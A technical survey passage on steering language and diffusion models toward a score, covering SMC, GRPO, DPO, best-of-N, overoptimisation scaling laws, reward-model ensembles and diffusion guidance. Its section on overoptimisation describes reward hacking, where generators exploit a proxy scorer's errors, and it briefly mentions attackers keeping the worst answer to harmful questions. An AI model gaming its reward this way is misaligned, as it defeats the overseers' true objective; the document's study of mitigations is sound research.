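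SMC uses the actual score at the end, which protects it against a poor value function. Its output approaches the tilted distribution as K grows, whatever values it uses along the way, though bad values require a larger K. Guided decoding and searches that permanently discard low-value prefixes lack this correction. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that pruning is safe only with a check that never rejects a prefix that could still succeed, and learned values generally don't guarantee this.

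*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines SMC with a few rollouts. The method extends 16 partial texts in blocks of 64 or 512 tokens. When resampling duplicates a low-scoring text, the method proposes a new last block and uses two rollouts from each version to decide whether to accept the new block. The table gives accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

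| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Best-of-N | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.2% |
| SMC without rollouts | 71.0% | 78.7% | 32.3% |
| SMC with rollouts | 79.0% | 87.8% | 38.4% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

The comparison between the two versions of SMC is the most informative, because they used the same scorers. The other baselines were at a disadvantage, since best-of-N ranked texts by their likelihood under the base model instead of by the score, and the reinforcement learning run trained only on mathematics. For programming, the SMC score came from running unit tests, which is also how HumanEval grades answers, so this result provides little evidence about steering with an imperfect score. The gains also require a lot of computation. On a subset of HumanEval, the method generated about 144,000 tokens per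 problem to reach 94%.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that one ordinary generation is enough. The basic tool is the policy gradient. The gradient of the average score with respect to the weights of the steered model q is

∇ E_q[r(x)] = E_q[r(x) · ∇ log q(x)]

This follows from ∇q = q · ∇ log q. To estimate the right-hand side, the training program samples texts from the current model, scores them and multiplies each text's log-probability gradient by its score. The program doesn't need the score's gradient, so either a unit test or a neural network can supply the score.

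Because log q(x) is a sum over tokens, the single score at the end multiplies every token's term. A good opening in a bad answer therefore becomes less likely along with the rest. Such errors average out over many samples, but they make the gradient noisy.

To include the KL penalty, the program replaces r(x) with

r(x) − α · log(q(x)/p(x))

If α = 0.5 and a text with a score of 2 has become 20 times as likely as under the base model, its adjusted score is 2 − 0.5 · log 20 ≈ 0.5. At the tilted distribution, every text has the same adjusted score, α · log Z, so shifting probability between texts gains nothing.

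Subtracting the same number from every score for a prompt leaves the average gradient unchanged, and a well-chosen number makes the gradient less noisy. PPO trains another large network, called a value network, to predict such a number at each token. Nikulkov used one network as both reward model and value network, which reduced peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19% without lowering quality.

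Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no value network, because its advantages come from the scores of a group of answers to the same prompt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose that four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 5. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5.

| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.33 |
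| 3 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.67 |

The update makes every token of the fourth answer more likely and every token of the other three less likely, in proportion to the advantages. Like PPO, GRPO limits the size of each update. With a typical limit of 20%, a token in the fourth answer stops contributing to updates from this batch once its probability has risen by a fifth. GRPO usually adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the scores.

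Any offset the scorer adds for a particular prompt cancels in the advantages, which suits preference models. Dividing by the standard deviation is more questionable. Scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.01 and 2.04 give the same advantages as the scores in the table, even if the differences are only noise. In effect, GRPO multiplies α by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores, so the KL penalty is 100 times weaker relative to the score on a prompt with these scores than on the one in the table.

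### Direct preference optimisation

Standard DPO needs only labelled pairs and no sampling during training. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues derive its loss from the tilted distribution. Solving the formula for the score gives

r(x) = α · log(q⋆(x)/p(x)) + α · log Z

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, but two answers to the same prompt share it, so it cancels from the difference between their scores:

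r(x₁) − r(x₂) = α · [log(q⋆(x₁)/p(x₁)) − log(q⋆(x₂)/p(x₂))]

For a model q in training, write h(x₁, x₂) for the right-hand side with q in place of q⋆. Substituting h for the score difference in the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss that depends only on the language model:

Loss = −(1/n) · Σ log σ(h(x⁺, x⁻))

The equation for the score difference holds for any score, including a laboratory measurement. DPO depends on preferences only through the Bradley-Terry assumption, which can fail. If people usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can represent their choices. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) avoids the assumption by looking for a distribution of answers that no other distribution beats on average. Its two methods leave the model's weights unchanged, and on three datasets they performed nearly as well as fine-tuned models.

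A modest preference can require a large change in the model. A 70% preference for x₁ over x₂ implies a score difference of about 0.85. With α = 0.1, the ratio q(x₁)/q(x₂) must then be about 4,800 times its value under the base model. The loss depends only on this ratio, so DPO can reduce the loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability goes to texts that nobody compared. If the labels are unanimous, only the length of training limits the change. A variant called IPO keeps the change bounded even then, because it uses the preference probability itself, which can't exceed 1, instead of its log-odds.

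### Using a numerical score with each method

Soft best-of-N, SMC and reinforcement learning can directly use a numerical score, such as a measured binding strength. The practitioner must still choose α in the units of the score, and one greatly overrated output can dominate. Reinforcement learning also needs a score for every new text, so a regressor has to replace a slow laboratory assay, and the generator can then exploit the regressor's mistakes.

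The simplest way to use numerical scores in DPO is to pair a high-scoring output with a low-scoring one for the same prompt and label the first as preferred. This discards the size of the difference, so scores of 5 and 2 produce the same label as scores of 2.01 and 2.00, and the loss treats both labels as certain. In their tutorial on inference-time methods, Uehara and colleagues make the related point that turning a score into training data can lose information that those methods use directly.

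Soft labels preserve the size of the difference between two scores. If the scores are 5 and 2, the program counts the first output as preferred with weight σ(3) ≈ 0.95 and the second with weight 0.05. The loss is then lowest when h equals 3, as the tilted distribution requires. However, differences of 6 and 12 produce weights of 0.998 and 0.999994, which are nearly impossible to tell apart in training.

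One can also drop the Bradley-Terry model and train h to match the score difference by squared error:

Loss = (1/n) · Σ (h(x₁, x₂) − (r(x₁) − r(x₂)))²

This loss has the same optimum and can distinguish 6 from 12, but it is sensitive to outliers. A single faulty measurement off by 20 units adds 400 to the sum. Like DPO, it uses only the outputs in its pairs, so the model may drift towards outputs that nobody scored.

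### Which method to choose

| Method | Cost per query | Access to the generator | Changing the goal | Exploitation of a faulty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N generations and N scores | Samples only | Swap the scorer | Grows with N |
| Guided decoding | One generation, plus value calls at every token | Next-token probabilities | Retrain the value function | Limited by α, but the value function adds its own errors |
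| SMC | K generations, plus values or rollouts | Ability to continue a partial text | Swap the scorer, and retrain any learned values | Limited by α, even with a large K |
| Reinforcement learning | One generation | Weights | Train again | Repeated search for high scores, limited only by α and the length of training |
| DPO | One generation | Weights | Collect new pairs and train again | No scorer to exploit during training, but errors in the labels remain |

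Best-of-N is the natural starting point because it needs no training and tests the scorer. If the highest-scoring texts from sets of 16 are no better than average by the true objective, there is little reason to train on that score.

Retraining becomes worthwhile when there are many queries and the goal is stable. Suppose a training run samples eight answers to each of 100,000 prompts, and the updates take twice as much computation as the sampling. The whole run then takes as much computation as 2.4 million generations. Best-of-16 needs 15 more generations per query than a retrained model, so retraining takes less computation overall after 160,000 queries.

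The methods that leave the weights unchanged are better when different users want different things. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), for example, automatically sets the trade-off between a reward and a safety cost, then passes the combined score to whichever of these methods the practitioner prefers. Some recent work also tries to go beyond what the base model produces. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses the reward model's gradient to choose a few extra tokens and inserts them into the text to steer the model toward better output.

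### Training a model for best-of-N

Many systems retrain the model and then use best-of-N. Standard training is not ideal for this, because it raises the quality of a typical answer, while best-of-N benefits from an occasional excellent one. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves that the usual KL-regularised training can still produce the best model for a given selection procedure if one transforms the score first.

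The method first draws 100 answers to each training prompt from the base model. It then replaces an answer's raw score with u, the share of those 100 answers that score lower, counting ties as half. This puts all prompts on the same scale from 0 to 1. For best-of-4, PPO uses exp(10u) as the score, which concentrates training on the very best answers. Raising u from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 11,800 to this score, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.90 adds only about 8,000.

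An attacker can do the reverse, asking a harmful question many times and keeping the worst answer. For this case, Balashankar and colleagues use −exp(−10u), which gives the most credit for improving the worst answers.

When a larger language model judged the answers, this training raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarisation compared with the best existing method. For the worst of several answers to harmful requests, the gain was up to 5%. The judge matched human preferences only about 77% of the time, so the smaller gains are less certain. The first step was also useful without best-of-N, since training on u alone gave results similar to GRPO's without sampling a new group of answers at every step. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) extends the idea to other selection procedures, including self-consistency, which returns the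 most common of several answers.

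## Setting how hard to optimise the score

Every steering method has a setting that controls how hard it optimises the score: α for the tilted distribution, N for best-of-N, and the length of the run for training. If the optimisation is too weak, good outputs stay rare. If it is too strong, the generator drifts toward outputs that the scoring function overrates, and the true objective falls while the score keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation or reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) argues that this happens with AI feedback and rule-based checkers as well as with human preferences, because each captures only part of what the designers want.

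### The rise and fall of the true objective

Tracking the true objective with human judges would take very many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

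The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and proxies. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using runs with N up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Under this formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25 nats and is back to zero at 25 nats.

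Random noise in the proxy can't alone explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score and never decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike the training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score declined less when they were used for optimisation.

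Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe number of nats for one method is a poor guide for the other. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but left the gold score unchanged, so it was in effect equivalent to stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

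DPO has no separate scoring function to exploit, yet it produces a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and the related method SLiC. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO barely did.

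### What N costs in nats

For best-of-N, researchers usually compute the KL divergence directly from N:

K = log N − (N − 1)/N

Let u be the share of the base model's outputs that score below a given output. For an ordinary draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, its density is N · uᴺ⁻¹. The divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-N draws, which is log N + (N − 1) · E[log u]. Since E[log u] is −1/N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

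The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence when ties can occur. If a model has only two outputs, each with probability one half, the divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For the outputs A, B and C in the introduction, best-of-4 diverges from the base model by 0.52 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. The formula is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to come up twice, as with most long texts.

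For N = 16, the formula gives 1.84 nats. If the base model's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no generator within K nats of it can raise the average score by more than σ√(2K), which here is 1.92σ. The best of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77σ above the mean, so best-of-16 achieves 92% of the possible gain. With a perfect scorer, all of that gain is a real improvement in quality. But returns diminish quickly, and going from 16 draws to 256 raises the limit only to 3.02σ.

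Real scores are rarely normal. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show how to estimate the limit for any distribution of scores before any training. Their method draws about 1,000 outputs per prompt from the base model, weights each by exp(r/α) and takes the weighted average score. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-N came close to the limit at every divergence, while the best runs of PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. However, best-of-N needed almost 10,000 draws per prompt to match the limit at the highest divergences.

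These limits apply to the score being optimised, so they don't show how much the true objective improves. But if people also label the sampled outputs, applying the same weights to their labels predicts the true objective at each α. As with soft best-of-N, a smaller α requires more samples.

### How much gain the labels can support

A scorer trained on few comparisons can't distinguish excellent outputs from good ones, however large the KL budget. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) found that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

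Their model has a large set of possible responses, whose true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability f. Annotators compare M pairs, chosen without regard to quality. The base model picks a suitable response without knowing any values, so its average is μ. The steered model may use the labels, but can diverge from the base model by at most K nats on average. Its gain G over the base model then satisfies

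G ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2fM)))

**The limit from the KL budget.** The introduction showed that E_q[r] − α · KL(q ‖ p) never exceeds α · log Z. Set α = 1 and use t · (R − μ) as the score, where R is the true value of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Here q and p each describe the values, labels and choice together. They differ only in how the choice is made, so the divergence between them is at most K. This gives

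t · G ≤ K + log E_p[exp(t · (R − μ))]

The base model's choice ignores the values, so under p the value R is an ordinary normal draw and the last term equals t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

G ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

With t = √(2K)/σ, both terms equal σ√(K/2), and they add up to σ√(2K).

**The limit from the data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. Let W be the highest value of R − μ among the compared responses that suit the prompt, or zero if none is above average. The gain can't exceed the average of W. On average, at most 2fM responses are both compared and suitable. Since exp(tW) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t · (R − μ)) over those responses,

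E[exp(tW)] ≤ 1 + 2fM · exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2fM) · exp(t²σ²/2)

By Jensen's inequality, exp(t · E[W]) is no larger than the left-hand side. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[W] ≤ log(1 + 2fM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2fM) in place of K, so the corresponding choice of t gives the bound σ√(2 · log(1 + 2fM)). Both bounds hold, which proves the result.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of pairs and a policy that come within a factor of about √2 of this limit when M and K are large. The argument for the upper bound doesn't require the labels to be comparisons. If a laboratory instead measures M outputs chosen without regard to quality, fM replaces 2fM.

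### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true objective, or gold score, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could reach on 128 new prompts using best-of-N, with N up to 8,192. They repeated the test with the tilted distribution instead of best-of-N, and with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

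Across ten combinations of proxy size, noise and method, a straight line in √(log M) fitted the peak gains with an R² of 0.947 to 0.992. In the combination where this fit was best, a line in log M reached 0.990, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. With noisy labels and the smallest proxy, log M fitted slightly better than √(log M). The experiments therefore show convincingly that gains grow very slowly with data, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M.

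The limit grows slowly with the number of comparisons, M. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only about 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. The relative increase is larger if few of the labels are relevant to any one prompt, because the limit starts lower. With f = 0.01, √(log(1 + 2fM)) rises by 84% over the same range.

All of these preferences were simulated, and no generator was trained. Larger datasets also covered more prompts, so the effect of more labels is mixed with the effect of more varied ones. The theory doesn't cover active rules such as DRTS, which use earlier labels to choose the next pair. It also treats the values of different responses as independent, whereas a real scorer can apply what it learns from one response to similar ones.

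Still, the law suggests that the KL budget should grow with log M. A smaller budget gives less improvement than the labels could support, and a larger one adds risk without adding attainable gain. Since f is unknown, a team has to find the best budget at one data size and adjust from there. If the true objective peaks at 3 nats with 10,000 comparisons, the budget could rise by about log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats with 100,000. For normally distributed scores, that means lowering α from 0.41σ to 0.31σ. For best-of-N, K is close to log N − 1 when N is large, so N can grow in proportion to M.

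### Stopping early

The rule still needs a starting point, and the score can't provide one because it keeps rising after output quality peaks. A team can save several checkpoints during training, use human ratings or the assay to evaluate a sample of outputs from each, and keep the best checkpoint. With best-of-N, one large pool of labelled outputs is enough to test every smaller N.

The best checkpoint may come very early. When Rafailov and colleagues allowed a large divergence, the models usually did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, and further training made them worse. DPO's training statistics were of little use for finding this point, because how accurately a model ranked preference pairs had almost no relation to its win rate.

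The peak is fairly flat. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-N, stopping at half the best KL divergence keeps 91% of the maximum gain, while going to twice the best keeps 83%, so if in doubt, it is better to stop too soon.

Stopping early avoids the decline in the gold score, but raising the peak takes something more, such as fresh labels. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a reinforcement learning run into k equal stages, and training a new proxy for each, would add b · d · log k to the final gold score. They assume that a and b stay the same from one stage to the next, and they did not test the prediction.

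### Ensembles

An ensemble of scoring functions can reduce overoptimisation if its members make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the members' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose three scorers rate two outputs, X and Y, and one scorer greatly overrates Y.

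| Output | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Y | 0.8, 0.9, 4.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The mean favours Y, and the two cautious rules favour X.

Coste and colleagues used five proxies that differed only in their random seeds, and treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true objective. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 draws, the cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The mean did overoptimise with the noisy labels. All three rules still beat the average single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With PPO, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered its final score on the true objective.

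Results with human preference data are less encouraging. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles whose members shared a pretrained network with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. For best-of-N summaries, the win rate over the starting model was 85.3% with a single scorer, 87.3% with a shared-network ensemble and 90% with a separately pretrained one. Subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their mean usually made little difference, and the plain mean was generally the best method or close to it. The evidence therefore supports using diverse members more strongly than it supports any particular way of combining them.

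Even separately pretrained scorers shared some mistakes, and disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal mistakes that its members agree on. About 8% of the answers in one preference dataset were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were. In another task, summaries doubled in length. When the goal was factual accuracy, the model wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

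Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as an ensemble grows, the model steered by the ensemble's mean score approaches the model steered by the average of every scorer the training process could produce. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of scorers in the ensemble. A larger ensemble therefore averages out the scorers' independent errors, but any error they all share because of the training process remains.

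Separate pretraining also takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a less compute-intensive alternative that puts three linear heads on one network. Under PPO, this ensemble reached a gold score similar to that of three full reward models. However, like any ensemble of heads, it can't detect flaws that the shared features don't capture.

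### Pessimism without an ensemble

Limiting how much more likely any one output can become also guards against overrated outputs, and it needs only one scorer. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) starts from the weakness of best-of-N, that it can make an output up to N times as likely as under the base model. If the scorer's root-mean-square error on ordinary outputs is ε, its average error on the selected outputs can therefore be as large as √N · ε. The paper proves that in some cases best-of-N gets worse as N grows past a certain point.

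Their alternative replaces the exponential weight of the tilted distribution with a linear one:

q(x) = p(x) · max(0, (r(x) − c)/η)

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a larger η keeps q closer to p. The formula is the exact solution when the penalty for moving away from the base model is based on (q/p − 1)² instead of the KL divergence. The squared penalty grows much faster as q/p increases. The algorithm draws N outputs to estimate c. It then draws more, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

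Suppose that one output in 10,000 is worthless but has a score of 10, and all the others have a score of 0. The scorer looks accurate, with a root-mean-square error of only 0.1. Yet best-of-10,000 returns the worthless output 63% of the time, and the tilted distribution with α = 1 returns it 69% of the time. The linear rule with η = 1 returns it only 0.11% of the time, but it would return that output just as rarely if it were excellent.

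For a fixed η, Huang and colleagues prove that the method's expected quality stays above a set level however many outputs it draws. On grade-school mathematics problems, where best-of-N's accuracy eventually falls, the linear rule's accuracy levelled off as N increased. A team can therefore choose N by its computing budget alone, but in practice it has to tune η against labels from the true objective, because the best value depends on the scorer's error and on how often the base model produces good outputs.

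## Steering a diffusion model while it generates

Guidance changes a diffusion model's denoising steps without retraining the model. Most scorers need a clean image, so guidance relies on a forecast of the score a noisy image will get once denoised. Some methods follow the gradient of this forecast toward images with higher predicted scores. Others use the forecast only to decide which of several noisy images to keep.

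### Exact guidance

Let λ = 1/α be the strength of the tilt, and define

h(xₙ) = E[exp(λ · r(x₀)) | xₙ]

The average is over the clean images x₀ that could have produced the noisy image xₙ. The function h is another form of the soft value function V, since V = (log h)/λ.

Imagine adding noise to images from the tilted distribution. At noise level n, the density of the results is

p⋆ₙ(x) ∝ ∫ p(x₀) · exp(λ · r(x₀)) · P(x | x₀) dx₀ = pₙ(x) · h(x)

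where P(x | x₀) is the Gaussian density of the noisy image given the clean one. The last step uses Bayes' rule, p(x₀) · P(x | x₀) = pₙ(x) · p(x₀ | x). Taking logarithms and gradients gives

∇ log p⋆ₙ(x) = ∇ log pₙ(x) + ∇ log h(x)

The left-hand side is the Stein score that a diffusion model would learn from tilted data. The base model already supplies the first term on the right, so adding ∇ log h to it at every step produces samples from the tilted distribution, apart from the error of taking finite steps. In the backward step from the introduction, the correction adds βₙ · ∇ log h(xₙ), slightly rescaled, to the drift, the non-random part of the step. Mathematicians call this change a Doob h-transform. The starting noise needs no adjustment, because pure noise contains almost no information about the clean image, so h is nearly the same for every starting point.

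### Approximating h

Since nobody can compute h exactly for a real image model, practitioners use one of three substitutes.

Classifier guidance learns h from data. Engineers add every level of noise to labelled images and train a classifier to predict the label from the noisy image. If the score is the log probability of some property y and λ = 1, then h(xₙ) is p(y | xₙ), which is what the classifier learns. For other scores, *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) suggests training a network on noisy images to predict exp(λ · r(x₀)) by minimizing squared error. The prediction that minimizes this error is the average of exp(λ · r(x₀)) given xₙ, which is h(xₙ).

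The learned network is fast to use, but each new scoring function needs its own training run. Accurate values don't guarantee accurate gradients. For example, an error of 0.001 · sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 1. *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Variationally Stable Doob's Matching* (Chang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on the network's gradient during training, and proves that the estimates of both h and its gradient then converge as the amount of data grows.

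Another option needs no training, because the denoiser already predicts a clean image x̂₀ from any noisy one. The introduction's formula linking this prediction to the Stein score is a version of Tweedie's formula from statistics. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) scores x̂₀ with an ordinary scorer and uses λ · ∇r(x̂₀(xₙ)) as the guidance. The gradient has to pass back through the scorer and the denoiser at every step, and in most image generators also through a decoder that turns a compressed representation into pixels.

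The weakness of DPS is that x̂₀ is an average of plausible images and may not be plausible itself. Suppose a noisy image could become a photograph with a giraffe on the left or one with a giraffe on the right. The denoiser's prediction then has a faint giraffe on each side. A detector might count two giraffes or none, although either finished image would contain exactly one.

The third approach samples k clean images that could have produced xₙ, averages exp(λ · r) over them and takes the gradient of the average's logarithm. Each sample must be generated by its own inner denoising run or by a separate network trained to finish denoising in a few steps, so k is usually small.

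### Errors at high noise

The coarse layout of an image takes shape early in generation, when the forecasts are worst. Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, explains why, using the plain average score in place of the soft value. In the notation of flow models, where t = 1 is pure noise, the gradient of this average is

(1 − t)/t² · Cov[x₀, r(x₀) | xₜ]

The covariance measures which changes to the clean image go along with higher scores. DPS replaces r with a linear approximation around x̂₀, which is inaccurate when very different images are still possible. A learned value function averages over its training images instead of the generator's outputs, and a very noisy input does little to correct the mismatch. Both errors vanish at low noise, when only one clean image is plausible. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a guided step with either method raised the HPSv2 score less than half as much at high noise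 as at low noise.

Kim's remedy takes one provisional denoising step, to 60% of the current noise level, and computes the gradient of a learned value function there. It then uses the chain rule to convert this into a gradient with respect to the current image, which requires a backward pass through the generator. A faster version replaces the backward pass with a small trained network. The table shows results for the same generator guided by HPSv2, with GenEval as a separate check on whether the images match their prompts.

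| Method | HPSv2 | GenEval | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.286 | 0.694 | – |
| DPS | 0.361 | 0.711 | 54.5 |
| Learned value function (StitchVM) | 0.366 | 0.647 | 17.8 |
| VaLoP | 0.382 | 0.726 | 30.4 |
| VaLoP-Fast | 0.387 | 0.702 | 15.4 |

The learned value function raised HPSv2 but made the images match their prompts less well than with no guidance. VaLoP improved both HPSv2 and prompt matching. But when Kim used VaLoP to guide the same generator by CLIP's similarity score, that score rose from 28.8 to 36.0 while the aesthetic score fell from 5.35 to 5.00.

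VaLoP makes the gradient of the plain average more accurate, but the exact correction uses the soft value. The difference between the plain average and the soft value matters even when the scorer is perfect.

### Why guidance overshoots

In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) studied a case simple enough to solve exactly, with a Gaussian base distribution of variance σ² and a score of −(x − a)², which peaks at a. They compared the tilted distribution with the output of guidance that uses one sampled completion at each step, in the limit of small steps. The symbol c denotes λσ².

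| | Exact tilt | One-sample guidance | Exact, c = 1 | One-sample, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull toward the peak | 2c/(1 + 2c) | √(πc) · e⁻ᶜ · erfi(√c) | 0.67 | 1.08 |
| Share of variance left | 1/(1 + 2c) | e⁻²ᶜ | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The pull is the distance the mean moves divided by its original distance from the peak. The function erfi(z) is (2/√π) times the integral of exp(u²) from 0 to z. With c = 1, the mean of the guided outputs is slightly beyond the peak, and the outputs vary much less than they should. With c = 3, they keep only 0.2% of the original variance, while the exact tilt keeps 14%. The scoring function has no errors here, so a better scorer or an ensemble would not help.

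The cause is a missing weight. With k completions, the guidance is a weighted average of the gradients of their scores, with weights proportional to exp(λ · score). Suppose λ = 1, the possible completions of a noisy value are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the score peaks at 3, and moving the noisy value shifts every completion equally. Completions near the peak, where the score is flatter, get more weight. With all completions included, their weighted mean is 2, and the guidance is 2 · (3 − 2) = 2.

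A single completion has a weight of 1 whatever its score, so the guidance is 2 · (3 − 0) = 6 on average, three times too strong. Two completions, at −0.5 and 0.5, give about 5.0. DPS also gives 6 here because the denoiser predicts 0, so DPS has the same bias as one-sample guidance for a Gaussian base and a quadratic score. Karan, Shah and Chen (2025) also note in *ReGuidance* that DPS is biased even when the base distribution is a standard Gaussian.

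Adding samples improves guidance slowly because correct guidance depends on completions around 2 or higher, and only 2.3% of draws exceed 2. The best of 8 draws averages 1.42, and the best of 100 averages 2.51. The best of k normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log k). Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that using k samples instead of one moves the finished outputs by at most a constant times √(log k), which matches this growth rate. They don't give the constant, so a practitioner can't use the theorem to work out how many samples a particular problem needs.

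### Damping the guidance

In the Gaussian case, one-sample guidance is too strong by a factor of 1 + 2λs², where s² is the variance of the clean output given the noisy one. Dandapanthula and Boffi therefore divide by this factor. With t = 1 for pure noise and t = 0 for a clean output, their damping schedule is

λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λ · sₜ²), where sₜ² = σ²t² / (t² + (1 − t)²σ²)

If λ and σ² are both 1, guidance starts at a third of its nominal strength, reaches half at t = 0.5 and is almost at full strength by t = 0.1. Damping takes no extra computation and recovers the exact tilt when the base distribution is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction.

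Reducing the constant λ cannot give one-sample guidance both the correct variance and the correct pull. Setting c ≈ 0.55 instead of 1 would leave the correct third of the variance, but the pull would then be 0.77 instead of the correct 0.67.

Real images aren't Gaussian and have no single variance, so σ has to be tuned. Dandapanthula and Boffi tested damping on FLUX.1-dev, an image generator with 12 billion parameters. When the score was the brightness of a circle in the top right corner minus the brightness elsewhere, ordinary guidance removed a welder from the picture to brighten the circle. Damped guidance also scored high but kept the welder. When the score was blueness, ordinary guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur, while damped guidance turned the background and the fox's sweater blue and left the fox orange. With ImageReward as the score, damping preserved details from the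 prompt that ordinary guidance lost, such as an archaeologist's brush.

Damping with one sample limited these distortions at least as well as using eight samples without damping. The evidence is mainly example images from one generator, so it shows that damping can help but not how often it does.

### Choosing between clusters

Damping corrects guidance within a single cluster of similar outputs. It doesn't move an output to a better cluster.

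Dandapanthula and Boffi demonstrate this with two well-separated clusters that the base model produces equally often. Outputs in the right cluster score 0, and outputs in the left cluster score −R. The exact tilt puts a fraction 1/(1 + exp(−λR)) of outputs in the right cluster, or 88% if λR = 2. Guidance from any finite number of completions puts 50% there, the same as no guidance, because the score is flat within each cluster and its gradient is therefore zero at every completion.

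Best-of-N selects by the score itself, so it fails only if all N outputs land on the left. It returns an output on the right with probability 1 − 2⁻ᴺ, which is 75% for N = 2, 87.5% for N = 3 and 99.9% for N = 10. In this example, N = 3 happens to closely match the tilt with λR = 2, and a larger N selects more strongly than that tilt.

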